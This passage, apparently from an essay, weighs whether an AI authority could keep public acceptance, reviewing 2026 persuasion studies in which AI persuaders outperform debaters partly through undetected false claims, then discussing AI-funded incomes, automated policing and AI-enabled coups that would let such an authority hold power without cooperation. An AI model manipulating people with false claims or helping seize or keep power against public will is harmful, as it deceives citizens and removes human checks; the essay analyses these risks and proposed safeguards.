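Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how well AI can persuade people in a series of experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged written messages with a persuader and then rated the policy again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The persuaders were AI systems, ordinary survey workers, winners of an online persuasion tournament or elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters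 chose the topics, had paid time to prepare and competed for cash prizes.

The AI systems raised agreement by about 13 points and the elite debaters by about 8, compared with a chat unrelated to politics. In another experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for a children's charity as professional fundraisers did.

The AI systems' main advantage was volume. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. AI limited to human length and speed did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants could barely tell when a persuader was making things up. Under an AI authority, people who could not detect false claims about a policy could not use those claims to judge how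 well the system governs.

But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most had taken part, the effect of talking to AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a human from 7.3 to 0.4. This kind of support would need constant attention, like the spinning plates in Gerschewski's comparison.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. The hidden arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage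 point on a yes-or-no question, and the open conversation moved it by 21 points. Chatbots cannot make people sit through such a conversation outside an experiment, so Velez and colleagues think earlier studies probably overstate the danger to democracies.

People also resist persuasion when they know it is being attempted. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people beforehand that a chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect by at least two points on each of the 60 British policy issues studied. Citizens would hardly need a warning to recognize that a chatbot defending the system that governs them was trying to persuade them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the large effects found in experiments have not appeared in the real world, and Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic,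 yet*, also expects persuasive ability to be harder to turn into real influence.

These findings make it unlikely that an AI authority could explain away a serious failure, but the participants were discussing policies, not the AI's own right to govern. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) points out that most research in this field measures changes of attitude and ignores whether people regard the practice as legitimate. An AI authority that also selected the news would have less need to argue, because it could leave out its failures. The Beijing students who received free access to foreign websites mostly did not look for the news they had been missing.

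### Payments and automated enforcement

An AI authority could pay people to accept it. If AI systems did most of the work in an economy, the government could tax the profits and give everyone an income, much as the Gulf monarchies share out oil revenue. These payments would give citizens a stake in keeping the system. But they would depend on the system's performance, so a failure that damaged the economy would reduce them just when the authority most needed support. The Gulf monarchies had savings to draw on when oil revenue fell, and they have never relied on money alone.

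Kulveit and colleagues worry more about what this kind of revenue would do to the government. States have had to look after their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. South Korea and Taiwan invested heavily in education to develop their economies, and Kulveit and colleagues think this helped produce democracy around two generations later. A state that lived on AI profits would have less reason to educate people or listen to them. Growth might then no longer create the large educated workforce that, in Huntington's account, demands a say in government, which would remove the second half of the performance dilemma.

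Automated policing would remove a further constraint, the government's dependence on human security forces. Kulveit and colleagues explain that a government cannot badly mistreat the groups its soldiers and police come from, and that individual officers can refuse orders. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025) makes the same point about power in general. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, but AI systems loyal to one person or a small group could replace all three. Strikes and civil disobedience would then lose much of their force.

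The largest difference between an AI authority and the governments in the historical record is that an AI authority might not need people's cooperation. Suharto resigned after ministers refused to serve, and East Germany's rulers fell after the police stood aside. In both countries, loss of acceptance ended the regime because it needed people to cooperate. An AI authority that justified itself by results could lose public acceptance at its first serious failure, but with automated police and an automated economy it could remain in power.

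How likely this is depends on how completely AI replaces people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues, among others, for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption while people gradually lose influence. If disruption caused by AI slowed its development, governments might still need many of their citizens. Governments can also deliberately preserve some of this dependence. Forethought recommends that they buy military AI from several suppliers, that developers build systems to obey the law instead of an individual leader, and that nobody command enough military AI to seize power. With such limits, an AI authority would still need people who could stop cooperating after a failure.
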